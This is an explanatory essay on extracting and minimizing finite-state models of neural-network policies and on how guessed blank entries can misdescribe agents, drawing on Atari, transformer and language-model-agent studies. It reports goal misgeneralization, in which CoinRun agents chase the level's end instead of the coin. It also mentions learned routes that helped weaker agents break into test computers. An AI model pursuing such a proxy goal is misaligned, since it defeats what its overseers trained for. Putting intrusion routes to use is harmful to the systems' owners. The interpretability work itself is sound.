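The winning team thought its most important method was matching the examples against standard functions. On some problems, all of its general methods scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The team sorted the input patterns and recognized several of these functions as parts of adders, multipliers and square-root circuits. An adder for two 16-bit numbers has 32 inputs and about 4.3 billion input combinations, so even 12,800 examples cover only 0.0003 percent of them. Once the team knew that the function was addition, it could fill in the rest.

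The notation also determines which functions can be written compactly. After the contest, the same team tried binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that separate branches can rejoin. The team used 6,400 examples, about 0.04 percent of the 16.8 million combinations, to learn whether the number of ones among 24 inputs is odd. The diagram for this function is small because at each input it only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even. A decision tree needs a separate branch for every combination, and the team found that trees could not learn the function even with 16 inputs.

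Sometimes a good result depended on luck. One team's decision-tree program learned to predict one digit of a sum with more than 90 percent accuracy. When the examples gave it no basis for choosing an input to test, it took the last one, which happened to be the most significant digit of one of the numbers being added. When the winning team shuffled the inputs, the program's accuracy fell to an average of 59 percent over ten trials.

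The winning team blamed failures of its diagram minimization mainly on wrong mergers "due to a lack of contradictory patterns". In the traffic-light table, S0 can merge with either S1 or S2 for the same reason. The team suggested that a simulator of the hidden function would help because it could supply the missing patterns.

The contest was also easier than describing an agent because the organizers sampled the training and test examples in the same way, so the tested blanks resembled the recorded entries. But rollouts leave blanks wherever the agent seldom or never goes, and those situations can differ systematically from the ones it visits.

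*ReducedLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that compression can fill entries without much loss of accuracy on familiar data. It compresses neural networks built into chips as lookup tables, which store an output for every possible input to each neuron. The method runs the training data through each network and marks any table entry the data never used as a don't-care. It then changes some of these entries so that parts of the tables match and can share hardware.

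| Network | Hardware tables before | After | Reduction | Accuracy before | After | With random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets, small | 4,387 | 2,786 | 36% | 72.525% | 72.525% | 72.494% |
| Particle jets, large | 95,251 | 58,409 | 39% | 74.906% | 74.904% | 74.746% |
| Handwritten digits | 53,548 | 47,484 | 11% | 95.760% | 95.750% | 95.417% |

Much of the reduction came from an older compression method that leaves every entry unchanged. Compared with that method, the don't-cares saved a further 8.7 percent on average.

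In a separate test, the researchers put random values in the unused entries, which lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.34 percentage points. Compression lowered it by at most 0.01 points. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that compression helps a network generalize, in line with Occam's razor. But their program keeps the network's original value wherever a change would not save hardware, while the random test replaced the unused entries regardless. Compression may therefore have lowered accuracy less partly because it changed fewer entries.

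Even random values did little harm to accuracy, probably because the test data seldom used those entries. A chip designer can accept that result if the chip will process similar data. Judging how well the compressed version describes the network would require comparing each changed entry with the network's original value. The researchers had those values but published only accuracy and hardware results.

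## How minimized machines misdescribed Atari agents

In research on Atari agents, some findings about an agent were based on guessed entries. Koul and colleagues minimized machines extracted from a network that played Pong and concluded that the agent reacts to each image and needs no memory. In *Understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) studied unminimized machines and concluded almost the opposite, that a Pong agent could play a fixed sequence of moves and ignore the images.

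### Two accounts of a Pong player

Minimization reduced the four Pong machines of Koul and colleagues from about 380 states each to three or four, and the score stayed at the maximum of 21. The smallest machine has ten observation symbols and three states, one for each action. According to the paper, a given observation always leads to the same next state, whatever the current state, so the machine amounts to a list of rules that match images to actions. Koul and colleagues took this as evidence about the recurrent network (RNN) itself, writing that such results indicate "the RNN is implementing purely reactive control".

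Koul and Fern also worked on the second study, in which Danesh and colleagues argue that minimal machines hide how an agent makes decisions. Minimization merges states whenever it is logically possible, so one state can stand for frames that look completely different to a person. They compare this to writing the shortest possible program for a task, which is usually hard to read. They kept the full machine and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long chain of states with a single arrow. The simplified drawing kept the decision points, which are the states where the next state depends on the observation.

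The Pong machines had very few decision points. The text describes one, which the agent reaches once per round and which leads into one of three loops. The results table lists two for one machine and none for another. The paper does not explain the mismatch, but the table may include states from the start or end of a game, when actions have no effect. In MsPacman, leaving out those periods reduced the count from 34 to 19.

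To see what the agent responded to at the decision point in Pong, the researchers compared frames that led into different loops and calculated which pixels accounted for the difference in their codes. The ball and the tips of the paddles mattered most. The frames were almost identical, and the agent was branching on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The pixel result alone might wrongly suggest that the agent was following the ball.

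Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such branches affected the score, using a procedure they call functional pruning:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send it down the most used branch instead.
3. Play the game again. If the score drops by more than a chosen tolerance, restore the branch.
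4. Continue with the other branches and the other decision points.

In Pong, the minimized machine had one loop left and still scored 21. It had become an open-loop controller, which carries out a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes. The same happened in the other six games.

| Game | Decision points before pruning | After | Score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
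| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| SeaQuest | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| MsPacman | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| SpaceInvaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |

The researchers acknowledge that pruning can change what the machine does, so a pruned machine is a new player rather than a description of the original agent. They also acknowledge that every deterministic game has a successful open-loop controller, since replaying an agent's moves reproduces its game. The Pong result goes slightly further, because one loop won both the odd and the even rounds. It shows that the agent could have ignored the screen in this version of the game without losing points.

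### How both accounts fit the same runs

Suppose a much simplified Pong agent repeats a five-step cycle and sees a different image at each step. Its rollouts produce this table.

| State | Action | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D | Image E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | up | blank | S2 | blank | blank | blank |
| S2 | up | blank | blank | S3 | blank | blank |
| S3 | down | blank | blank | blank | S4 | blank |
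| S4 | stay | blank | blank | blank | blank | S5 |
| S5 | down | S1 | blank | blank | blank | blank |

Only five of the 25 cells are filled. If an analyst fills the rest of each row with that row's one recorded entry, the agent moves from S1 to S5 in order, whatever it sees. If the analyst instead fills the rest of each column with that column's one recorded entry, the agent reacts only to the current image. Both versions reproduce the rollouts exactly.

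If the ball bounces unexpectedly while the agent is in S1, and image D appears instead of B, the clock version still goes to S2 and moves the paddle up, as it always does at that point. The reactive version goes to S4 and keeps the paddle still, as it always does for image D. The rollouts contain no such bounce, so they are consistent with both predictions.

The clock needs all five states, but the reactive version needs only three, one for each action, because S1 and S2 become equivalent, as do S3 and S5. A program that minimizes the number of states and can fill the blanks freely will therefore produce the reactive version.

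Whenever each image is always followed by the same action, the minimization program can merge all the states that share an action, and the resulting machine appears to need no memory. The program would produce the same result for an agent that ignored the screen. Koul and colleagues' four Pong machines have almost as many observations as states, and three of them shrank to exactly one state per action.

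Pong's still frames give another reason to doubt that the network used each image as a reactive player would. A frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so in ordinary Pong, a player that saw only the current frame would often not know where to go. In the deterministic version, a frame can work as a timestamp, because the same frame tends to appear at the same point in the same sequence of events.

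But calling the agent open-loop also makes assumptions about the table's empty entries. If every state occurred with only one observation, the machine would have no decision points even if the agent watched the ball closely. For Boxing, Koul and colleagues looked at minimized machines with 13 or 14 states and concluded that their agent used both memory and observations. Danesh and colleagues found no decision points among the 1,097 states of their Boxing machine and concluded that their agent relied on memory instead. But a transition table with about one filled cell per state cannot show whether the agent also used observations.

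### Evidence that the blanks mattered

Neither paper attributes the three-state Pong machine to blank entries. That explanation is inferred from their published figures, because the papers and their appendices do not describe how the minimization treated blanks. Neither do the instructions for the published code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)* (2018) reproduces. The transition table sketched on a conference poster by Koul and colleagues has no blank cells.

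The paper cites Paull and Unger for its minimization, and their method skips blanks when it compares two states. The size of the reduction also suggests that blanks did not count as differences. If they had, states that occurred with different images could not have merged, and most of the 380 or so states would have remained.

More direct evidence comes from machines that had no decision points before minimization. Danesh and colleagues minimized one such Pong machine to three states, all of them decision points. They repeated the analysis on agents trained with a newer algorithm, R2D2. The Pong and Boxing machines from these agents also started with no decision points. Minimization reduced the Pong machine from 291 states to three and the Boxing machine from 1,320 to 15, making every remaining state a decision point without changing the scores.

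Correct minimization cannot create a decision point in a table with no blanks. If the next state never depends on the observation before equivalent states merge, it won't depend on it afterward. The new decision points can appear only when the program merges states that lead to different next states on different images, which it can do only if each state has a blank where the other has an entry.

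The smallest Pong machine has ten observation symbols, which also suggests that blanks remained after minimization. Koul and colleagues merge observations that have identical transitions. If each observation led to the same state from all three rows, merging would leave at most three symbols, one for each destination. Some of the ten columns must therefore share a destination and differ in some other way, most likely in which cells are blank. The claim that the current state makes no difference would then hold only for the filled cells.

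Minimization shrank the Bowling machines much less when their tables had almost no blanks. The altered network of Koul and colleagues gave every frame the same code, so each table had a single column. Minimization reduced one machine from 49 states to 33 and another from 26 to 24. The R2D2 machines of Danesh and colleagues had hundreds of observation codes, and minimization reduced one from 781 states to 7 and another from 718 to 4. The comparison is not exact because the agents were different.

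Koul and colleagues conclude that their Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop. The machine is good evidence for this because its transition table has a single column. The same is true of their Freeway agent, whose machine has one state and always moves up. Even so, a frame unlike any in the rollouts might get a new code and change what the network does.

### Tasks with random starts

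In a deterministic game with a fixed start, a correctly minimized machine must score the same as the full one, because every run uses only recorded entries. If the starting position varies, a new run can reach an entry that was never recorded, and the scores can differ, as they did in Lunar Lander and Acrobot.

| Task | Results from | Score before minimization | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Danesh and colleagues | 204.9 | 147 |
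| Lunar Lander | Ecosyste.ms | 198 | 115 |
| Acrobot | Danesh and colleagues | −77.1 | −86 |
| Acrobot | Ecosyste.ms | −73.95 | −89.4 |

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the code's results page lists a score of 500 both before and after minimization cut the number of states from 27 to 4.

Wrongly filled blanks would explain the drops, but the cause is not established. Chance differences between test runs could account for part of the drops, especially in Acrobot. The full machines also have blanks, so their scores depend on what the program does when it reaches one. The published descriptions leave out this behavior.

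On the same page, the score for the Atari game Chopper Command apparently fell from 4,000 to 1,890 after minimization, though one number is missing from that row. If the game was deterministic and had a fixed start, like the researchers' other Atari games, blanks cannot explain this drop. The minimization may have been faulty, or the researchers may have tested the two machines differently. Either problem could have affected the control tasks too.

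Functional pruning gave different results on the control tasks than on Atari. It left two decision points in Acrobot, where the score went from −77.1 to −80.7, and two in CartPole, where the score stayed at 500. The CartPole machine switches between pushing left and pushing right, mainly according to how fast the pole is moving. Pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from a Lunar Lander machine. So the procedure does not always produce an open-loop controller, and when starting states vary it can identify observations that the machine needs.

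Danesh and colleagues also tried their method on Atari games with randomness, but it did not produce machines they could easily analyze. They suggest that the method may be inadequate, or that the networks may store many fixed sequences of actions and match each new observation to the closest sequence. If the second explanation is right, a Pong agent that met an unexpected bounce might switch to the sequence for the most similar stored moment, so it would neither ignore its observations nor act on the current one alone.

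### An error from before minimization

Some misdescriptions arise before any states are merged, during the conversion into discrete codes. This conversion caused the altered Breakout network to stop pressing the fire button after it cleared the first board. Koul and colleagues extracted 1,898 states from their best version of the altered network and minimized them to eight without changing the score, but that score was still far below the original network's. A reader of the eight-state machine might wrongly conclude that the original agent does not know how to continue after clearing a board.

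The loss was similar in Space Invaders, where the original network scored 1,820 and the best altered version scored 1,430. Minimization again left the altered version's score unchanged. An analyst can detect this kind of error only by comparing the extracted machine with the original policy.

### Where minimization found the right machine

The method did well on tasks for which Koul and colleagues already knew the smallest correct machine. In three of these tasks, the environment moves between four hidden modes, and the agent must choose the action that matches the current mode. In Amnesia, each observation reveals the mode. In Blind, the modes follow a fixed sequence and the observations are random numbers, so the agent must count steps. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when a new mode begins, so the agent needs both observations and memory.

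The other tests used the Tomita grammars, seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. One of them accepts any string that does not contain 000.

| Task | States before minimization | Machines that matched the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 of 4 |
| Blind | 12–15 | 4 of 4 |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 3 of 4 |
| Tomita grammars | 13–518 | 11 of 14 |

The paper lists one Blind machine with 5 states before minimization and 10 after, which is impossible because minimization cannot add states. Ecosyste.ms lists 15 states before minimization, and the table uses that number.

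The failures came from networks that were already making mistakes. The Tracker machine that did not match had 50 states instead of 10, and its altered network was 98 percent accurate. Two of the three Tomita failures involved grammar 6, which accepts a string if the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three. Three states are enough, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12. The original network was only 99 percent accurate on that grammar. The third failure was the 115-state machine for grammar 5, although the paper's text lists grammar 6 as the only exception.

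The paper does not report how many cells were filled, but these tables were probably much fuller than the Atari ones. The Tomita tables have only two columns, and random strings can supply either symbol in any state. The other three tasks have five to eight observation codes, compared with more than 370 in Pong. The minimized Amnesia machine has four states and four observation symbols, which is what a full table should give for an agent that needs no memory.

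Blind is an especially useful comparison with Pong because its agent really does play a fixed sequence. Its observations are random, so over a long run each state occurs with many different observations, all leading to the same next state. Minimization therefore could not make the next action depend on the observation, and it produced the correct machine, with ten states and one observation symbol. If the environment had instead shown a different fixed number at each of the ten steps, each with its own code, and the blanks had been left free, the smallest machine would have had only four states, one for each action. The agent would have seemed to react to every number and need no memory, although it was only counting steps.

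## Whether agreement on familiar inputs predicts behavior on unfamiliar ones

An extracted model can match every recorded run and still be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, as the Pong machines and the error limit for small machines illustrate. To find out how often this happens, researchers have fitted models on one kind of input and tested them on another.

### Simplified versions of transformers

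Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified trained networks using familiar sequences, then compared the simplified versions with the originals on new sequences. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models. In a process called attention, a transformer compares a query vector at each position in a sequence with key vectors from earlier positions, and relies most on the symbols whose keys match best.

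The first task was to close brackets correctly. The network learned from 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and had to choose the right type of closing bracket. The researchers simplified its attention in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the center of its cluster.
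- They made each position use only its single best match.

The first two methods relied on a sample of 1,000 training sequences. Many extraction methods form their states by similar clustering.

A simplified version of the network that kept only four directions agreed with the original nearly 100 percent of the time when the test sequences repeated bracket patterns from training with different types of bracket. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often made a different choice, so an analyst who relied on it would have predicted failures that did not happen. Simplifying the network by clustering produced a similar gap.

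The third method uses no data, and its simplified version matched the original network on new patterns too. The two diverged only on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Anyone using the simplified version to predict the original's behavior there would have missed some of the original's mistakes.

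Friedman and colleagues think the simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates such a loss on a small scale. With only the two main directions of its internal vectors, a network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify a hard feature better than chance. A driving policy's memory of a depot sign could be a weak feature of this kind. If most routes never pass a depot, clustering might erase that memory with little effect on fidelity.

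Friedman and colleagues point out that fitting the simplified model on more varied data might narrow the gap. But a feature that varies little even in varied data can still matter in rare cases.

They also trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The worst case was a part of one network that seemed to copy words from earlier in the text. After they simplified it, agreement on repeated words was 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

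Agreement was about as high on Java functions nested more deeply than the training functions as on familiar ones, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. So unfamiliar input does not always reduce agreement, and the size of any drop depends on which features the new cases require.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Predicting the next step correctly is also weak evidence that a model has the right states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transformers that learned to give directions in Manhattan. Here the network is the model and the street map is the system it should describe. The researchers knew the map, so they could check the network's predictions anywhere.

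Three networks were each trained on a different set of routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. One set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and the third random walks. The test routes used start and destination pairs that did not appear in training. All three networks chose a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97 percent of cases.

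A model can pass a test of whether its next moves are legal even if it represents little of the system. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. In more than 99 percent of board positions no column is full, so a program that picks a column at random always makes a legal move there. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ in which moves are legal only many moves later.

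The researchers therefore compared longer continuations in two tests. In the first, two routes have led to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. If it doesn't, it has in effect split one state into several. In the second, the situations differ, so when a continuation is legal in only one of them, the network should allow it only there. A network that fails this test has in effect merged states that should stay separate.

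| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations, share of differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map needed streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Random errors did not explain this, because adding them at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a much more accurate drawing.

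These faults had little effect until Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
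| Shortest, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest training routes average about 40 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would contain at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually caused a failure.

Random walks probably helped because they include positions that an efficient route never reaches. The network trained on altered street lengths was just as large, so size does not explain the difference. But the random-walk network also learned from about three times as many sequences, which may have contributed.

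The detour test shows a weakness in checking an extracted model step by step against recorded runs. In those runs, the policy always continues from positions that its own earlier actions produced. A single unusual event can put the policy in a position where the model has merged states it should have kept separate, and every later prediction may then be wrong.

### Agents with two possible goals

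A short rule such as "the agent goes to the coin" is also an extracted model, and it can fail even if the agent remains competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents trained on many levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

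In the training levels, where the coin was at the right-hand end, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" predict the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

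The number of coins collected can hide the problem. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels with random placement, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's score is therefore little evidence that it was looking for the coin. It continued to the right after passing the coin, and it may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was good at avoiding danger.

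The agent could also have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, because the training levels ended at a wall. To distinguish these two rules, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

During training, a component of the trained system called the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the agent learns to choose actions that lead to high estimates. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an analyst who had looked only at the critic could have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

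Other agents made similar mistakes:

- One agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.
- Another learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases.
- A third received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys that it could not use.

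Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made goal misgeneralization in CoinRun much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to find it anywhere.

A few unusual levels among the rollouts would also help an analyst tell the rules apart, but an average score might still hide the difference between them. If 2 percent of the levels have a moved coin and "go to the coin" is wrong only on those levels, the rule still predicts the outcome correctly in at least 98 percent of all levels. The analyst therefore has to report the moved-coin levels separately.

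### When an extracted automaton covers every length

Extraction can sometimes establish that a network will be right on inputs far outside its training data. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained it on every string up to length 10 and found it could also handle strings of length 10,000.

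They extracted an automaton after each round of training:

1. Take the network's memory vector before it has read anything as the start state.
2. Feed the network a 0 and a 1 from that state, and record the two new memory vectors.
3. If a vector is the same as an earlier one, draw the transition back to the earlier state. If not, add a new state.
4. Repeat from every new state.

Early in training, the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string. A full tree for strings up to length 10 has 2,047 states but does not determine what happens after the eleventh symbol. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state already in the automaton. At that point the network also became accurate on strings of every length tested.

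The final automaton had more states than necessary, but Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to two:

| State | Output | Next symbol 0 | Next symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

The table covers inputs of every length because the network starts in a listed state and each symbol takes it from one listed state to another. It is therefore in a listed state after 11 symbols, 10,000, or any other number.

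This argument holds only if every cell has an entry and every entry leads to a listed state. The traffic-light table has blanks, so it meets only the second condition. Van Rossem and Saxe could avoid blanks because their network accepts either symbol at any time.

The memory vectors also have to be identical for the network to treat them the same way on all future inputs. If an analyst merges vectors that are merely close, small differences could grow over a long string. The test at length 10,000 is evidence that this did not happen here.

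Accuracy on the training strings could not show whether a network had learned the rule. Networks with too little training data or larger initial weights still fit their training strings, but they were right only half the time on strings of length 100, no better than guessing. With enough data and small enough initial weights, accuracy at that length jumped to 100 percent. The automaton distinguishes the two outcomes because it is a tree that keeps growing when the network fails on long strings and a closed table when it succeeds.

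Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on tasks based on randomly generated automata. Even so, a closed table covers new sequences only if they are made up of symbols it lists. A driving policy's closed table for steady red lights, for example, would not determine how the policy responds to a flashing one.

The method also suits transformers less well than recurrent networks, which update a single memory vector with each symbol. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe saw a pattern of mergers in the attention but not in the hidden layer. How a transformer could learn a general rule through such mergers remains unclear, so the closed-table argument does not extend directly to agents that run on large language models.

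### Replaying new runs of language-model agents

For language-model agents, most of the evidence comes from new runs of the same kind. Cho and colleagues built each machine from 80 percent of a dataset's runs and replayed the other 20 percent. Replay fitness, the share of a run's steps for which the machine has a transition, averaged at least 0.997 on each of the twelve datasets.

Each machine has a start state and one state for each type of activity, such as searching or editing, so the current state records only the latest activity. A new run replays perfectly if every pair of neighboring activities in it occurred somewhere in the training runs, even if its full sequence did not. Most held-out runs had a sequence of activities that never occurred in training.

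High fitness on held-out runs is good evidence that the machine has most of the transitions it needs for similar runs. It isn't enough by itself, because a machine can also score well by allowing everything. For example, another algorithm in the comparison merged all its states into one and scored 1.000. Cho and colleagues' machines were much stricter, rejecting every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of sequences made by shuffling real runs.

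But replay does not test whether the machine stores any information from before the latest activity. Suppose we record the traffic-light agent's observations and actions in one list and build a machine from it in the same way. One run contains "city sign, go, red, stop" and another contains "depot sign, go, red, go". The machine allows both "stop" and "go" after "red", because each followed "red" in some run. It would therefore also accept "depot sign, go, red, stop", which the agent never does.

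The same machine would accept a run with a red light before any sign, whether the vehicle stopped or drove on, because every neighboring pair in "clear, go, red, stop" and "clear, go, red, go" occurs in the rollouts. The original table has a blank for this situation, but replay would score it as fully covered. In an article about their work, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell whether a run that uses only observed transitions is legitimate.

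These extra sequences come from the merging method. Cho and colleagues called the machine "provably minimal" in an earlier abstract but dropped the claim in their later paper, where they explain that the smallest automaton for a finite set of recorded runs would have no loops. Their machines have loops, which let them replay new runs but also accept sequences that the agent might never produce.

Allowing the right next step is also easier than predicting it. On a dataset of customer-service runs for a telecom company, the machine replayed the runs perfectly (fitness 1.000). Yet a language model given the machine's transition probabilities and likely continuations predicted the next activity correctly only 45.6 percent of the time. The machine was still useful, since another method reached 28.5 percent without it.

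Fitness did not separate successful runs from failed ones either. Cho and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Fitness alone scored about 0.50, the same as guessing. Other features, such as how often a run visited each state and how unlikely its transitions were, scored up to 0.94.

### Changing the model, the tools or the task

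Cho and colleagues also tested what happens when a different language model does the same tasks with the same tools. Using runs from four models in three areas of customer service, they built a machine from one model's runs and replayed another model's runs on it. They then repeated this cross-model test for predicting failures.

| Area | Fitness, same model | Fitness, different model | AUROC, same model | AUROC, different model |
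|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.905 |

Fitness fell by at most 0.038, while the ability to predict failures fell by as much as 0.15. The new model mostly used familiar transitions, but those transitions were less reliable signs of failure. A single machine built from all four models' runs scored 1.000 on each model, but this is a weaker test of transfer because no model was held out.

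They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts seem to shape the machine more than the choice of language model does. If so, changing them is more likely to make the machine wrong than changing the model is, but the comparison between models holds them fixed.

Replaying runs from one dataset through a machine built from another gave a fitness of 0.00 to 0.51. The datasets can differ in tools, tasks and types of activity at once, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of a single new tool or a revised prompt. Replacing 10 percent of the activities in a run with random ones from the same dataset lowered fitness to between 0.63 and 0.82.

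A drop in fitness can alert an operator to unfamiliar behavior, but some changes in behavior would not lower fitness. For example, a new prompt might make an airline's agent look up each booking as before but then give the customer wrong advice. If the machine records only that the agent sent a text message, and not what the message said, the run still replays perfectly.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report a test on held-out runs. They had only 20 runs for each of the 12 computers their agent tried to break into. A behavior that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in any of 20. The agent could take at most 20 turns per run, so the model for each computer summarizes no more than 400 steps. One of the models has 57 states, so its transition probabilities are estimated from an average of at most about seven steps per state.

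The researchers tested whether the learned models could help weaker agents. One small language model broke into the test computers in 1 of 60 attempts on its own, and in 23 of 60 when a program followed the learned model and suggested one step at a time. With an even smaller language model, successes rose from 3 to 17. But when the researchers gave that agent the most common successful route in full, instead of step by step, it succeeded only once.

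The learned models therefore contain useful routes, but the experiment does not measure how well the models predict the behavior of the agent that produced the original runs. The weaker agents also worked on the same 12 computers. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say varied or changing tasks may cause problems for their method, and they leave that question to future work.

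## Testing the policy where the model is blank

An analyst who still has the policy can often replace a guess about a blank entry with an observation. The network produces an action for any input, so the analyst can create the missing situation and record what the policy does:

1. List the blank cells of the original table, because minimization may already have filled some of them.
2. Rank the blanks by how likely the agent is to reach them and how much harm a wrong prediction could do.
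3. Put the policy in the highest-ranked situation and record its action.
4. Supply further observations to find out which state the policy has moved to.
5. Fill in the cell and update the list, because the new entry may make other blanks reachable.

On one-sign routes, the analyst tests the cell for S0 and red first, because it is the only blank in the traffic-light table that the agent can reach at first and a wrong prediction there could cause a collision. The analyst can place a red light before the first sign in a simulator and let the vehicle drive up to it. It is quicker to reset the network's memory to its starting value and feed it an image of a red light.

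The cell holds a next state, so one action is not always enough to fill it. The table shows which action each possible next state predicts after the last observation in a sequence.

| Observations | Red leads to S0 | Red leads to S1 | Red leads to S2 | Red leads to S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | go | go | go | stop |
| red, red | go | stop | go | stop |
| red, city sign, red | stop | unknown | unknown | unknown |

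If the vehicle stops at the first light, S3 is the only candidate. If it drives through the first and stops at the second, the answer is S1. If it drives through both, S0 and S2 remain, and telling them apart requires a test that goes through another blank, the cell for S2 and a city sign. The analyst can compare "red, city sign, red" with "depot sign, city sign, red". If the first red light led to S2, the vehicle was in the same state after "red" as after "depot sign", so it must act the same way at the end of both sequences. If it acts differently, S2 is ruled out.

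The policy may also be in a state that the table lacks. Suppose the vehicle stops at the first light, which suggests it is in S3. From S3, the recorded entries predict that it will drive on when the road clears and stop at the next red light. If it drives through that light instead, none of the four states fits and the table needs a fifth state.

### When a test can mislead

Feeding observations straight to the network is fast, but the analyst has to keep them consistent with the agent's actions. For example, a vehicle that has just driven through a light would not see the same light again. A simulator keeps the observations consistent automatically, although it can be wrong about rare situations.

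An analyst can also skip the opening part of a test by loading a memory vector from a rollout and supplying the missing observation. However, the agent may never receive that observation while holding that memory. For example, if each route has only one sign, a vehicle that remembers a depot sign never sees a city sign. The risk is greater if the analyst constructs the memory, such as by averaging a cluster of vectors or decoding an unused code, because the network may never form that memory itself, in which case its response reveals little about the agent.

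Each cell also stands for many situations, so the analyst should vary the images and the memory vectors within it. If the policy chooses its actions at random, the analyst should repeat each test.

Some situations are too dangerous to stage, some depend on people who would behave differently in a test, and others take too long. In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) reports that learning a three-state model of a real messaging system took about 260 seconds because each interaction was slow, while learning a simulated machine with 2,000 states took about one second.

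### Learning a machine by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, chooses the tests automatically and builds a complete machine from the answers. It relies on a teacher that answers two types of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a sequence of inputs and the teacher returns the system's response. In an equivalence query, the algorithm submits a whole machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the machine and the system differ.

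L* keeps its answers in an observation table, separate from the transition table. Each row is a sequence of observations the system has already received, and each column is a possible continuation. L* treats two sequences as leading to the same state if their rows match. When one more observation produces a row that doesn't match the row of any existing state, L* adds a state.

Suppose the real driver stops at red lights unless the latest sign was a depot sign. L* would learn this as follows:

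1. It asks for the action at the start and after each single observation. The vehicle stops only after "red", so L* adds a second state for that sequence.
2. It asks what happens after "red" and one more observation. Every answer matches one of the two states, so L* proposes a machine that stops at every red light.
3. The teacher returns the counterexample "depot sign, red", after which the vehicle goes.
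4. L* adds a column for the action after one more red light. The row for "depot sign" now differs from both states and becomes a third.
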